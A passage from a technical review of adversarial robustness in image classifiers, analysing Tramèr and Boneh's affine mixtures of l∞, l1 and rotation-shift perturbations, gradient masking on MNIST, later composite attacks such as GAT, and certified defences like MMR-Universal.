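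Tramèr and Boneh tested Kang and colleagues' Frank-Wolfe attack for l1 alone, but didn't try this search on mixtures. The l1 attack did much worse than SLIDE on undefended networks, even with up to 1,000 steps. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this to its step size, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t. That schedule suits convex problems, where the algorithm can recover from early mistakes. A network's loss has many local peaks, so an attack that takes its longest steps first is more likely to settle on a poor one.

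They believe this but report no test of it. If they are right, the problem is the schedule, and a Frank-Wolfe attack with longer late steps could still work on the hull. At least one other sparse attack, SAIF, has since used Frank-Wolfe. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) describes SAIF as optimising an l1-limited mask together with an l∞-limited perturbation.

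### What the networks lost

Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks only on networks trained with the "max" strategy. They trained a separate model for each pair of perturbation types, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a much larger wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. The l∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the now-standard value. They measured each accuracy on 1,000 test images.

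| Dataset | Perturbation types | Union accuracy (%) | Affine accuracy (%) | Further images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l∞ and RT | 83.8 | 62.6 | 212 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ and RT | 65.7 | 56.0 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ and l1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 31 |

On MNIST, accuracy was a quarter lower against mixtures of noise and rotation than against the union of the two. On CIFAR-10, the relative drop was about 15% for noise and rotation and 5% for l∞ and l1.

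The union test for l∞ and RT was already thorough, with the full grid of 775 transformations and l∞ attacks from 40 random starting points on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. A few more single-type attacks might have made the models misclassify some extra images, but probably not 212 on MNIST or 97 on CIFAR-10, so mixing very likely caused most of these two losses. Tramèr and Boneh had also proved that combining these two types can make a stronger attack even against a linear classifier.

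The loss of 31 images (3.1 points) to l∞ and l1 mixtures is harder to interpret, and the 2019 paper describes it in two ways. According to the abstract, affine attacks "further degrade the accuracy of adversarially trained models", which is literally true of all three pairs. In discussing the results, however, the paper concludes that mixtures of norm-bounded noise are no stronger than the union, despite this loss, and that Claim 3 would predict this if networks are nearly linear close to the data.

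### Counting the same images twice

A statistical test for two independent samples would support the discussion. If accuracy were 61.1% on one group of 1,000 images and 58.0% on a different group of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.2 to 7.4 points. That interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

Tramèr and Boneh report the same network's accuracy under union attacks and under affine attacks, which include union attacks as a special case. An ideal affine attack therefore succeeds on every image that a union attack does, so chance variation between groups of images can't explain the gap in accuracy. The useful number is how many images withstand every single-type attack but fall to a mixture, and a tester can find it only by comparing both attacks' results on each image.

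The two accuracies don't determine that number. An affine attack with a random β almost never puts the whole budget into one type, so it may miss some images that fall to a full-strength l1 or l∞ attack. The made-up counts below match both published accuracies:

| | Withstands the mixtures tried | Falls to a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Withstands the union attacks** | 571 | 40 |
| **Falls to a union attack** | 9 | 380 |

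Here 611 images withstand the union and 580 withstand the mixtures, as in the experiment. The mixtures defeat 40 images that the union attacks do not, so only 571 images withstand both. Since the affine set includes the single-type attacks, affine accuracy would be 57.1%, not 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh's paper gives only the totals. If they counted the union attacks as part of the affine attack, the lower left cell is zero and there are exactly 31 new failures.

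### Could extra search explain the 31 images?

Even a paired count shows only that the mixed attack succeeded on images where the single-type attacks had failed. Each of the 31 images may also have a plain l1 or l∞ perturbation within budget that fools the network but that the earlier attacks missed. The affine runs gave the attacker new random starting points, more gradient steps and a different search path. Some of those runs would have had a β close to 0 or 1, making them almost single-type attacks. Any of this could lower measured accuracy even if mixing itself gave no advantage.

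It is unclear how much extra search the affine attack involved, because the paper doesn't give its number of restarts and the released evaluation scripts contain no settings for it. The scripts run each single-type gradient attack for 100 steps from 20 random starts and once more for 1,000 steps, a total of 3,000 gradient computations per image. If the affine attack used 20 restarts with 100 steps for each of its two parts, it would have added another 4,000 per image.

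Running more attacks can lower measured accuracy even when the perturbation budget stays the same. Tramèr and Boneh's l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE. Adding EAD and the Pointwise Attack, which needs no gradients, lowers this to 16.4% at the same l1 budget, a loss of 30 images from extra search alone. On the network Tramèr and Boneh used for the mixtures, the same two attacks lowered l1 accuracy by only six images, from 63.1% to 62.5%. If those attacks had found nearly all the l1 failures, extra search would explain only part of the loss of 31 images.

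They may have missed more, because SLIDE can leave part of its l1 budget unused. As Croce and Hein (2021) point out in *Mind the Box*, it first projects a perturbation onto the l1 ball and then clips the image's colour values to the valid range, 0 to 1. Suppose two colour values start at 0, the l1 budget is 2 and a step proposes the changes (3, 1). Projection gives (2, 0), and clipping then gives (1, 0), which uses half the budget. The nearest valid perturbation within the budget is (1, 1), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein prove that the two-step method never uses more of the budget than an exact projection and often uses less, so the attack doesn't search parts of the threat model.

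They also show that the best number of values to change in one step depends on the image and the gradient, whereas SLIDE always changes the same percentage. Their own attack, l1-APGD, uses the exact projection and changes many values per step at first, then fewer as the search proceeds. It found more adversarial examples than SLIDE at the same budget, and they conclude that earlier work had overestimated l1 robustness.

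Shirian and colleagues ran l1-APGD and SLIDE on four undefended networks, two for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100. l1-APGD's success rate was four to eight percentage points higher than SLIDE's. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SLIDE did better, succeeding on 71.1% of images compared with 63.5% for l1-APGD. A tester who runs only one of these attacks can therefore miss many failures.

Shirian and colleagues also compared nested threat models, but they restricted the attacker instead of giving it more options, as affine attacks do. They kept the l1 budget fixed and limited how much any single value could change. On the same vision transformer, a limit of 4/255 raised l1-APGD's success rate from 63.5% to 67.3%. Every perturbation allowed under this limit is also allowed without it, so they attribute such increases to the behaviour of a search with limited computation. The increase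 is larger than Tramèr and Boneh's gap, even though it can't reflect a real advantage. However, the networks in these comparisons had no adversarial training, and the effect of search may be smaller on a defended network.

Pixel limits could also account for some of the 31 images. Tramèr and Boneh's code checks only that the final image is valid. Under that rule, a mixture can beat the union even against a linear classifier, as in the earlier example with six heavy colour values.

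So the experiment is weak evidence that norm mixtures are stronger than the union, and it can't establish that they are no stronger. More search with single-type attacks could shrink the gap by lowering the 61.1%, while a better choice of β could widen it by lowering the 58.0%. The experiment suggests that mixing l∞ with l1 noise damaged this network much less than mixing noise with rotations damaged its counterpart, which lost three times as many correctly classified images to a cruder search.

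### Why there is no norm mixture result for MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh left norm mixtures on MNIST untested because of the gradient masking in their networks there. The thresholds that cause it are visible in the first layer of an l∞-trained network. Nearly all its filters have very small weights, except for three that act on one pixel at a time and compute either

$$\max(0,\ \alpha(x - 0.3)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max(0,\ \alpha(x - 0.7))$$

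for some positive α. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1 (ink). An l∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a background pixel only to 0.3, where the first filter still outputs zero, and can lower an ink pixel only to 0.7, where it is still active. The attack therefore never switches these filters on or off, and they give the network real robustness to l∞ noise.

An l1 attacker can change the filters' output by raising a few background pixels well past 0.3. But the filters are flat at 0, where these pixels start, so a small increase in a pixel has no effect through them, and the gradient that PGD follows doesn't reveal which pixels to choose. Attacks that use only the network's predictions avoid this problem because they can make a large change and check whether the label flips.

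Comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't exposes the masking. Gradients give an attack more information, so it should normally do more damage. The entries below are accuracies in per cent under two attacks that use gradients, SLIDE and PGD, and two that don't, Pointwise and Boundary.

| Network | SLIDE (l1) | Pointwise (l1) | PGD (l2) | Boundary (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on l∞ | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 |
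| MNIST, trained on l1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 69.7 |
| MNIST, trained on l2 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 |
| MNIST, "max" on all three | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, "max" on l∞ and l1 | 63.1 | 83.4 | – | – |

Gradient attacks do more damage than gradient-free attacks to the networks trained on l1 or l2 noise, as is normal. On the l∞-trained network, gradient-free attacks do more damage, by more than 50 percentage points. This network even scores higher under l2 PGD than the network trained on that attack (78.1% against 74.7%), although the Boundary attack shows that it has little l2 robustness.

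The "max" network has learned the same thresholds. No single gradient-based attack in the tests reduces its accuracy below 70%, but its union accuracy is only 52.4% once the gradient-free attacks are included. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that adversarial training itself can produce gradient masking. Training uses only gradient-based attacks, so the network can lower its loss by masking its gradients instead of becoming robust.

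A gradient-based attack on mixtures would have the same problem with flat steps. Its l∞ part can raise a background pixel only to 0.3β, which is below the threshold for any β less than 1, so the filters' gradients still don't help the l1 part. The accuracy measured under this attack might well have been above 52.4%, even though the attack's threat model is larger than the union. A fair test would have needed a gradient-free attack on mixtures, which Tramèr and Boneh didn't build.

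Tramèr and Boneh could still test l∞ noise with rotations on MNIST, because l∞ PGD doesn't appear to suffer from masking there. On CIFAR-10, the "max" network keeps 83.4% accuracy under the Pointwise attack and 63.1% under SLIDE, so the gradient-based attack is the stronger one, as is normal without masking. This comparison rules out masking as severe as that of the l∞-trained MNIST network, but it doesn't prove that SLIDE found every l1 failure on CIFAR-10. One of their NeurIPS reviewers also noted that the masking seemed specific to MNIST.

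### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of these affine attacks on newer models, so the three accuracies from 2019, each from a single network, remain the main direct evidence.

The closest later experiment is in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the attack computes the best l1, l2 and l∞ moves and chooses one of the three for each colour value. To choose, it gives each value a mixture of the three moves, adjusts the proportions by gradient ascent, and keeps the move with the largest share. It then projects the values assigned to each norm onto that norm's ball, using the norm's whole budget.

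This makes it a full-budget combination. With their CIFAR budgets of ε∞ = 0.03 and ε1 = 12, the attacker could raise twelve values from 0 to 1 and change all the others by 0.03. The 400 largest changes would then add up to about 23.6, even before the attacker uses the l2 budget. By the largest-entries test, they may add up to at most 12 in an affine perturbation, so this perturbation is outside the affine set.

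Tran and colleagues compared their attack with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on three l∞-trained ImageNet networks. Their attack left accuracies of 53.5%, 39.4% and 31.7%. The l∞ version of AutoAttack, the most damaging single-norm attack on each network, left 55.4%, 47.0% and 37.9%. Their attack also had a larger total budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from mixing. Union accuracy could be lower than the AutoAttack figures, because those use the most damaging norm for each network instead of for each image.

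On l∞-trained CIFAR networks, the l1 version of AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than the combined attack did. The combined attack's threat model includes every perturbation that l1 AutoAttack can produce, because it allows every colour value to be assigned to l1 with the same l1 budget. The combined attack did worse only because its search, which ran for 20 steps per image, failed to find those perturbations.

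## Why is noise combined with rotations and shifts a stronger attack?

Noise combined with rotations and shifts is a stronger attack because a small movement can do as much damage as a large one, which leaves most of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove in their Theorem 4 that such mixtures are stronger than the union attack, which uses only one type of perturbation at a time. This holds even against a linear classifier, where mixing l∞ and l1 noise gives no advantage. The large accuracy losses in their experiments are consistent with this. The size of the advantage depends on how the tester measures the budget for rotations and shifts.

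### Moving one strong feature

The proof uses the same artificial task as before, with one strong feature x₀ and many weak ones. The features sit on a grid, like the pixels of an image. The weak features all have the same distribution, so shuffling them has no statistical effect and a rotation or shift matters only because it moves x₀. Tramèr and Boneh therefore model a small rotation or shift as a swap that puts x₀ in one of N positions, including its own. For shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

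They also change x₀ from exactly 1 or −1 to a Gaussian with mean y. Otherwise, a classifier could find x₀ after a move by looking for either of those exact values.

Noise and movement disrupt different features in this task. With 200 weak features, a classifier that uses only x₀ makes errors on at most 8% of inputs under l∞ noise of size 2η, which is enough to reverse the weak features. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions where x₀ might be makes errors on at most 5% under the RT attack. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least about 42.5%.

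### An input that only a mixture defeats

Theorem 4 assumes a linear classifier that gives x₀ the largest weight and every weak feature a smaller positive weight. Swapping x₀ with a weak feature xᵢ lowers the score of an input with label +1 by

$$(w_0 - w_i)(x_0 - x_i)$$

The damage is large when x₀ is high, xᵢ is low and the classifier gives position i little weight. The proof constructs an input that withstands every attack in the union but not a mixture of them. In units where full-strength l∞ noise lowers the score by 1.0, Tramèr and Boneh set the features so that the best available swap also lowers it by exactly 1.0 and the input starts with a margin of 1.1.

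| Attack | Loss from the swap | Loss from noise | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| l∞ noise at full strength | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| RT with all 49 positions | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| RT with 2 of 49 positions, noise at 47/49 strength | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.86 |

The mixture needs only two positions, the original and the one where x₀ does the most damage. This takes 2/49 of the budget, about 4%, and leaves the attacker 96% for noise. Noise does the same damage after the swap as before it, because its effect on a linear classifier depends only on the weights.

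Any margin between 1 and 2 − 2/49 (about 1.96), not just 1.1, withstands both single-type attacks but fails against the mixture. Inputs close enough to the example also have margins in this range, and they occur with positive probability because the features are Gaussian. The affine error is therefore strictly higher than the union error, but the theorem doesn't quantify the difference, which is tiny if such inputs are rare under a given classifier.

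### Why the averaging argument fails

With l∞ or l1 noise, an attacker who uses a fraction β of the budget does at most a fraction β of the full damage to a linear classifier's score. If the attacker splits the budget between the two, the total damage is at most a weighted average of what each does at full budget, so mixing them gains nothing over the stronger one. A swap can't be done partially, so it does its full damage once the attacker can reach the right position.

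Let D(β) be the largest loss that the spatial part can cause with a share β of its budget. In the units above, the mixture's total loss is

$$D(\beta) + (1 - \beta)$$

Let D(β) be the loss caused by a share β of the spatial budget. If the full budget causes a loss of 1, the mixture causes D(β) − β more loss than the union. This gain is zero if loss grows in proportion to the budget, and positive if a small share of the budget causes more than a proportional share of the loss. In the proof's example, D(β) is 1 at β = 2/49, so the gain is 47/49.

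### Counting positions, pixels or degrees

The value of β at which the damaging swap becomes available depends on how the positions are ordered. In the proof, Tramèr and Boneh put the N positions in a fixed order, with the best one right after the original, and give an attacker with share β the first βN of them. In an image, starting with the nearest positions would be more natural. Shifts of up to 1 pixel cover 9 positions, shifts of up to 2 pixels cover 25, and shifts of up to 3 pixels cover all 49.

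The experiment scales distances instead of counting positions, so a one-pixel shift uses a third of the budget. The table shows both methods applied to the same example, with a margin of 1.1 and a value of 1.0 for the best swap.

| Distance of the best swap | Share if positions count | Score left | Share if pixels count | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9/49 | −0.72 | 1/3 | −0.57 |
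| 2 pixels | 25/49 | −0.39 | 2/3 | −0.23 |
| 3 pixels | 49/49 | 0.10 | 3/3 | 0.10 |

When the best swap is one or two pixels away, the mixture succeeds under both methods, though by a smaller margin under the one that counts pixels. When it is three pixels away, the move uses the whole budget and leaves none for noise. Of the 48 positions other than the original, 24 are at this distance. If a classifier gives all weak features the same weight, the best swap is equally likely to be at any of the 48, so it uses the full budget half the time. The attacker may then still do well with a nearer swap that causes slightly less damage.

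Theorem 4 still holds if the budget is measured in pixels and the limit is 3, because the proof can use an input whose best swap is one pixel away. It fails under that measure if the limit is one pixel. The theorem instead counts positions. A one-pixel limit allows nine, and the attacker needs only two of them, which leaves 7/9 of the budget for noise and gives a score of −0.68. With the same attacker, classifier and input but a budget measured in pixels, every whole-pixel swap uses the entire budget, so mixing gains nothing.

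Adding rotations widens the difference between scaling each limit by β and allowing a fraction β of all transformations. The experiment scales the limits on horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle by β, which leaves the attacker only about β³ of the possible transformations. At β = ½, the limits are 1.5 pixels and 15 degrees, which cover an eighth of the original range. Allowing half of all transformations would raise the limits to 2.4 pixels and 24 degrees, with the same noise. The experiment therefore restricted the attacker more, and counting transformations could only have lowered the measured affine accuracies, given an equally good search.

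*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) instead represents rotation, shift, scaling and cropping as changes to the six entries of a transformation matrix, and limits the norm of those changes. A larger shift therefore leaves less room for rotation, whereas an RT attack can use its full 3 pixels and 30 degrees at once. This measure also requires the tester to make a choice, because the units of the image coordinates determine how many degrees of rotation count as much as a one-pixel shift.

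### How networks respond to rotation

There is evidence that a small rotation can also do disproportionate damage to a network, although networks aren't linear and rotations aren't swaps. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack with limits of 3 pixels and 30 degrees that Tramèr and Boneh later used. In its plots for an ImageNet network, the angles that fooled the network often formed several separate intervals. A network can therefore misclassify an image at one angle and classify it correctly at a larger one. The attacker gains nothing by turning such an image further and can use the rest of the budget for noise.

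The irregular response also makes the most damaging transformation hard to find. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy against a gradient-based search over rotations and shifts, 20.1% against the worst of ten random transformations, and 2.8% against a full grid search. A network trained with random rotations and shifts kept 79.9% against the worst of ten and 58.9% against the grid. Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack used random sampling, so it may have missed many successful mixtures. Their union test used the full grid, so the gap they measured is more likely too small than too large.

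Training against l∞ noise gave little protection against rotations. Engstrom and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under the grid attack from 2.8% to only 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. They also added l∞ noise to rotated and shifted images, keeping the full limits on both, and the two accuracy losses roughly added up. Most later researchers have studied this kind of full-budget combination.

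### Full budgets for noise and rotation

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) argues that an affine attack "unreasonably constrains" the attacker. In the paper's threat model, the attacker first rotates and shifts the image within the full RT limits, then adds l∞ noise at full strength. The paper defends this choice by noting that a person can't tell a rotated image with this noise from the same rotated image without it.

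Rowe and colleagues prove that, on a version of the artificial task, no linear classifier sign(w·x) does better than guessing against this attacker when the noise can shift each feature by 2η and the strong feature can move to an eighth of all positions. The noise reverses the weak features, so giving weight to positions that the strong feature can't reach only helps the attacker. The classifier has to spread its weight evenly over the reachable positions, or the attacker will move the strong feature to the position with the least weight. But with even weights, the reversed weak features outweigh the strong one. With 200 features, 25 reachable positions and η = 0.071, the 24 weak features together contribute −1.7 on average, while the strong feature contributes at most about 0.86 after the noise.

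They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on an image and on a perturbed copy of it. The l∞ budget was 0.031, close to the standard 8/255, and the RT limits were again 3 pixels and 30 degrees. The entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Trained against | No attack | l∞ | RT | Union | Both at full budget |
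|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Union | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both at full budget | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| l∞, RT or both, at random | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The union-trained network's accuracy falls by almost 36 points when the attacker switches from the union to full-budget combinations. Surprisingly, training only on combinations doesn't give the best defence against them. The network trained on a random choice of l∞ noise, RT and their combination kept 35.3% accuracy, and its union accuracy was within a point of the union-trained network's. It also took less time to train, about 30 hours compared with 50.

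The training attack may explain part of this. It draws ten random transformations, keeps the worst one, and only then computes the noise. This assumes that the most damaging transformation on its own is also the best one to combine with noise, which is true for a linear classifier but not necessarily for a network. Rowe and colleagues tested with a full grid and a stronger noise attack but kept the same two-stage approach, so the true accuracies under full-budget combinations could be lower than those in the table.

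### Combining colour changes, warps and noise

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had already combined three perturbation types at full budget in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. Their ReColorAdv attack applies one function to every pixel's colour, for example turning all red pixels slightly lighter. They combined it with l∞ noise of up to 8/255 and a warp that moves pixels by small amounts. A TRADES network trained only on l∞ noise classified 59.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under recolouring, 53.6% under noise and 26.6% under the warp. Accuracy fell to 22.0% under recolouring and noise together, and to 5.7% under all three.

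They also prove that combining types allows perturbations that neither type allows alone. Suppose the attacker darkens a whole grey image by the maximum proportion and then brightens one pixel by the full noise budget. If some other pixel is bright enough, neither darkening nor noise alone could produce the result. But the proof uses both budgets in full, so it can't show that a mixture with a shared budget would do more damage than the union.

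The order in which an attack applies transformations can affect the result. Adding l1 noise and then l∞ noise gives the same image as adding them in the reverse order, apart from clipping, but rotating a noisy image also rotates the noise. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) searches for the best sequence of attacks with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate sequences over several rounds. This was faster than Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning.

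In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) use gradients to find the order in which to apply the six components of their composite attack: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and l∞ noise. Each component has its own full budget. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can shift the hue to any point on the colour wheel, rotate the image by up to 10 degrees, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, change brightness by up to 0.2 and add noise of up to 8/255. The brightness change alone can shift every colour value by 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the noise budget.

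The attack works as follows:

1. Start with an order for the components and random settings within their limits.
2. Apply the first component and improve its setting with up to ten gradient steps, then do the same for each later component on the image produced so far.
3. If the network still classifies the image correctly, update the order and try again, for up to five orders.

Six components can come in 720 orders, so trying them all would be slow. Hsiung and colleagues keep a table of weights for how strongly each component belongs in each position. They build a substitute image in stages, each a weighted average of all six components' results, and use its gradient to find which weights would raise the loss. They then rescale the table until every row and column sums to 1, and convert it into a definite order. They use the weighted averages only to choose the order, although the averages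 resemble an affine mixture. In the attack, every component acts at up to its full budget.

The order of the components considerably affects the attack's strength. An l∞-trained ResNet-50 kept 10.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the six components were applied in random order and 3.7% when the attack chose the order by search. On ImageNet, changing the contrast before adding noise fooled an l∞-trained network on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. This is probably because noise computed last fits the final image, while a later contrast change can weaken noise already added.

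### Generalized adversarial training

To defend against these sequences, Hsiung and colleagues propose generalized adversarial training (GAT), which fine-tunes an l∞-trained network on composite examples, with the components in either random or searched order. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, for the original kind of l∞-trained ResNet-50 and for a GAT network trained on searched orders.

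| Attack | l∞ training | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| Hue | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Saturation | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| Rotation | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Brightness | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Contrast | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| l∞ noise | 53.5 | 46.6 |
| All except l∞ noise | 21.3 | 66.6 |
| All six | 3.7 | 21.8 |

Testing attacks one at a time hardly shows how weak l∞ training is against sequences of attacks. The l∞-trained network keeps at least 70% accuracy under each of the five colour and rotation attacks, but only 21.3% when all five are combined. GAT raises the combined figure to 66.6%, but its accuracy is about five points lower on clean images and seven points lower under l∞ noise.

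The abstract overstates GAT's robustness by describing it as robust to any combination of the tested attacks. Its accuracy falls to 21.8% when l∞ noise is combined with the other five attacks, less than half of its accuracy under noise alone. Hsiung and colleagues don't report union accuracy, so it is unclear how much of this drop depends on combining attacks. Some images that GAT classifies correctly under l∞ noise may be misclassified after a hue change or rotation alone. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) later used the composite attack in a search for network designs that resist several perturbation types.

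### Separating mixing from extra budget

When a network fails against a full-budget combination, the cause may be the extra budget, the mixing or both. We can calculate both effects for a linear classifier. Suppose l∞ noise and another perturbation type each lower the score by 1.0 at full strength. The table gives the largest drop in score from combining them. Swaps of up to 3 pixels are measured in pixels.

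| Combined with l∞ noise | Union | Shared budget | Both at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening the whole image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A swap 3 pixels away | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A swap 1 pixel away | 1.0 | 1.67 | 2.0 |

Darkening by half the allowed proportion changes every pixel by half as much, so it behaves like ordinary noise and the averaging argument applies. The same is true of a brightness change. The swap rows assume that no other swap does any damage. The full-budget loss is 2.0 in every row, so a full-budget test alone couldn't distinguish these cases, even though mixing contributes nothing in the first two and most of the increase in the third.

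Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) made a rare comparison on a real network in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. They combined l∞ noise with a warp that moves each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels, and varied both limits. The network was a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained on the full-budget combination. The third column adds up the shares of the two full budgets. The last column gives the average perceptual distance from the original images, measured with LPIPS, a metric based on a neural network's internal activations that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

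| Noise limit | Warp limit | Total budget | Accuracy (%) | LPIPS (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | 1 | 36.1 | 2.83 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 1 | 24.3 | 5.00 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 pixels | 1 | 28.2 | 2.67 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 pixels | 1.25 | 22.8 | 2.63 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 2 | 9.7 | 4.13 |

An attack using half of each budget left 28.2% accuracy, between the results for the two single attacks. The full warp alone reduced accuracy further. Accuracy fell to 9.7% only when the attack used both full budgets, so most of the combination's strength seems to come from the larger total change. β was fixed at ½ for all images, so this isn't a full affine test. An attacker who chose β for each image might have reduced accuracy well below 24.3%, and so might a union attacker.

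When Jordan and colleagues plotted accuracy for many pairs of noise and warp limits, the lines of equal accuracy were almost straight. On average, the attacker could trade noise for warp at a nearly constant rate, as with two kinds of noise. This may be because the warps moved pixels only short distances. When a pixel moves by less than one pixel along a row or column, interpolation changes its value in proportion to the distance, so half the movement does about half the damage. A 30-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels, much too far for this proportion to hold.

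LPIPS, a perceptual distance, is another way to measure the size of an attack. Adding a quarter of the warp budget to full-strength noise lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 22.8%, and the average LPIPS distance also fell, from 2.83 to 2.63. The combined attack was therefore smaller than noise alone by LPIPS, even though it exceeded the shared budget by a quarter. Jordan and colleagues also removed the fixed limits and searched for successful attacks with the smallest LPIPS distance against a noise-trained network. Noise alone and noise with warps both fooled the network on every image tried, but the average distance was 0.231 for noise alone and 0.158 for the combination.

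## Can a proof of robustness cover mixed perturbations?

A proof of robustness covers every mixture of l∞ and l1 noise if it holds on a convex set that contains both norm balls. Separate proofs for the two balls don't guarantee robustness to mixtures. The main published results for several norms, from Croce and Hein and from CURE, a later training method, rely on separate proofs, so they certify the union of the balls but not every mixture.

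A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same everywhere in some set around an input, following the definition of certifiable robustness in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Unlike a failed attack, a certificate shows that no attack within that set can change the prediction, including attacks not yet invented.

Verifiers, the programs that look for certificates, usually compute a lower bound on the margin, here the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. If the bound is positive over the whole set, the classifier is robust there. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive because the true minimum may be higher than the bound, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains. Researchers therefore often report both the share of images on which an attack succeeds, which is a lower bound on the true error, and the share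 without a certificate, which is an upper bound.

Two separate certificates, one for each ball, cover only the star-shaped union of the balls, not the gaps between its tips. A more precise verifier can't extend this coverage. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the classifier g classifies a typical input correctly under every l∞ and every l1 perturbation within budget, so a perfect verifier would certify both balls, but the mixture with β = 2/3 still fools g.

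### Certifying one linear piece of a network

If both balls fit inside one of the polytopes on which a network of rectified linear units is linear, the result for linear classifiers covers the whole affine set. Checking this for one image is cheap. The faces of the polytope and the decision boundaries inside it lie on flat surfaces, each given by an equation v·x + a = 0, and a single pass through the network supplies all the coefficients. The distances from the image to such a surface are

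$$d_1 = \frac{|v \cdot x + a|}{\|v\|_\infty}, \qquad d_\infty = \frac{|v \cdot x + a|}{\|v\|_1}$$

A surface with d₁ above ε₁ and d∞ above ε∞ does not intersect either ball. Because the surface is flat, it does not intersect their convex hull either. If this holds for every surface, no mixture can change the label of a correctly classified image.

Croce and Hein use this argument to prove that the smallest l1 and l∞ distances to any of these surfaces guarantee robustness in every lp norm in between, up to the hull radius in their Theorem 3.1. They state the result only for lp balls, but their proof shows that no surface enters the hull, so the same calculation certifies every mixture whose budgets are those two distances.

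Ordinary training produces polytopes too small for this to be useful. Croce and Hein's MMR-Universal enlarges them by adding a penalty to the training loss. For each training image, it takes the nearest polytope faces and all the decision boundaries, and for each one adds

$$\lambda_1 \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\right) + \lambda_\infty \max\!\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\right)$$

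The penalty is zero once a surface is at least γ1 away in l1 distance and γ∞ away in l∞ distance, and it rises steadily as the surface gets closer. A misclassified image counts as having a negative distance to the decision boundary, which raises the penalty further. Croce and Hein found that setting γ1 and γ∞ to one to two times the test budgets usually worked best. They also penalise many faces at once, because moving only the nearest face would enlarge the polytope slowly. The number of faces penalised starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and falls to 5%.

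They tested on 1,000 images per dataset with small budgets: ε∞ = 0.1, ε2 = 0.3 and ε1 = 1 on MNIST, and ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.1 and ε1 = 2 on CIFAR-10. The entries are percentage error rates under the union of the three balls.

| Training | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, not certified | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, all three norms | 4.9 | 100 | 57.1 | 100 |
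| Certified, l∞ only | 4.8 | 100 | 51.9 | 100 |
| MMR-Universal | 12.4 | 20.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

The true union error of the MMR-Universal network on CIFAR-10 is therefore between 63.8% and 64.6%. The other two networks may well be more robust, since attacks did less damage to them, but the verifiers could not prove robustness for any image. Certificates transfer between norms even less well than measured robustness does. On MNIST, the network with certified l∞ training had l∞ certificates for 95.6% of images and l1 certificates for none, although l1 attacks succeeded on only 3.6%.

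MMR-Universal's guarantees come with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 47.0% of clean images, compared with 35.4% for the adversarially trained one. The test budgets are also only a quarter of the standard ε∞ and a sixth of the standard ε1.

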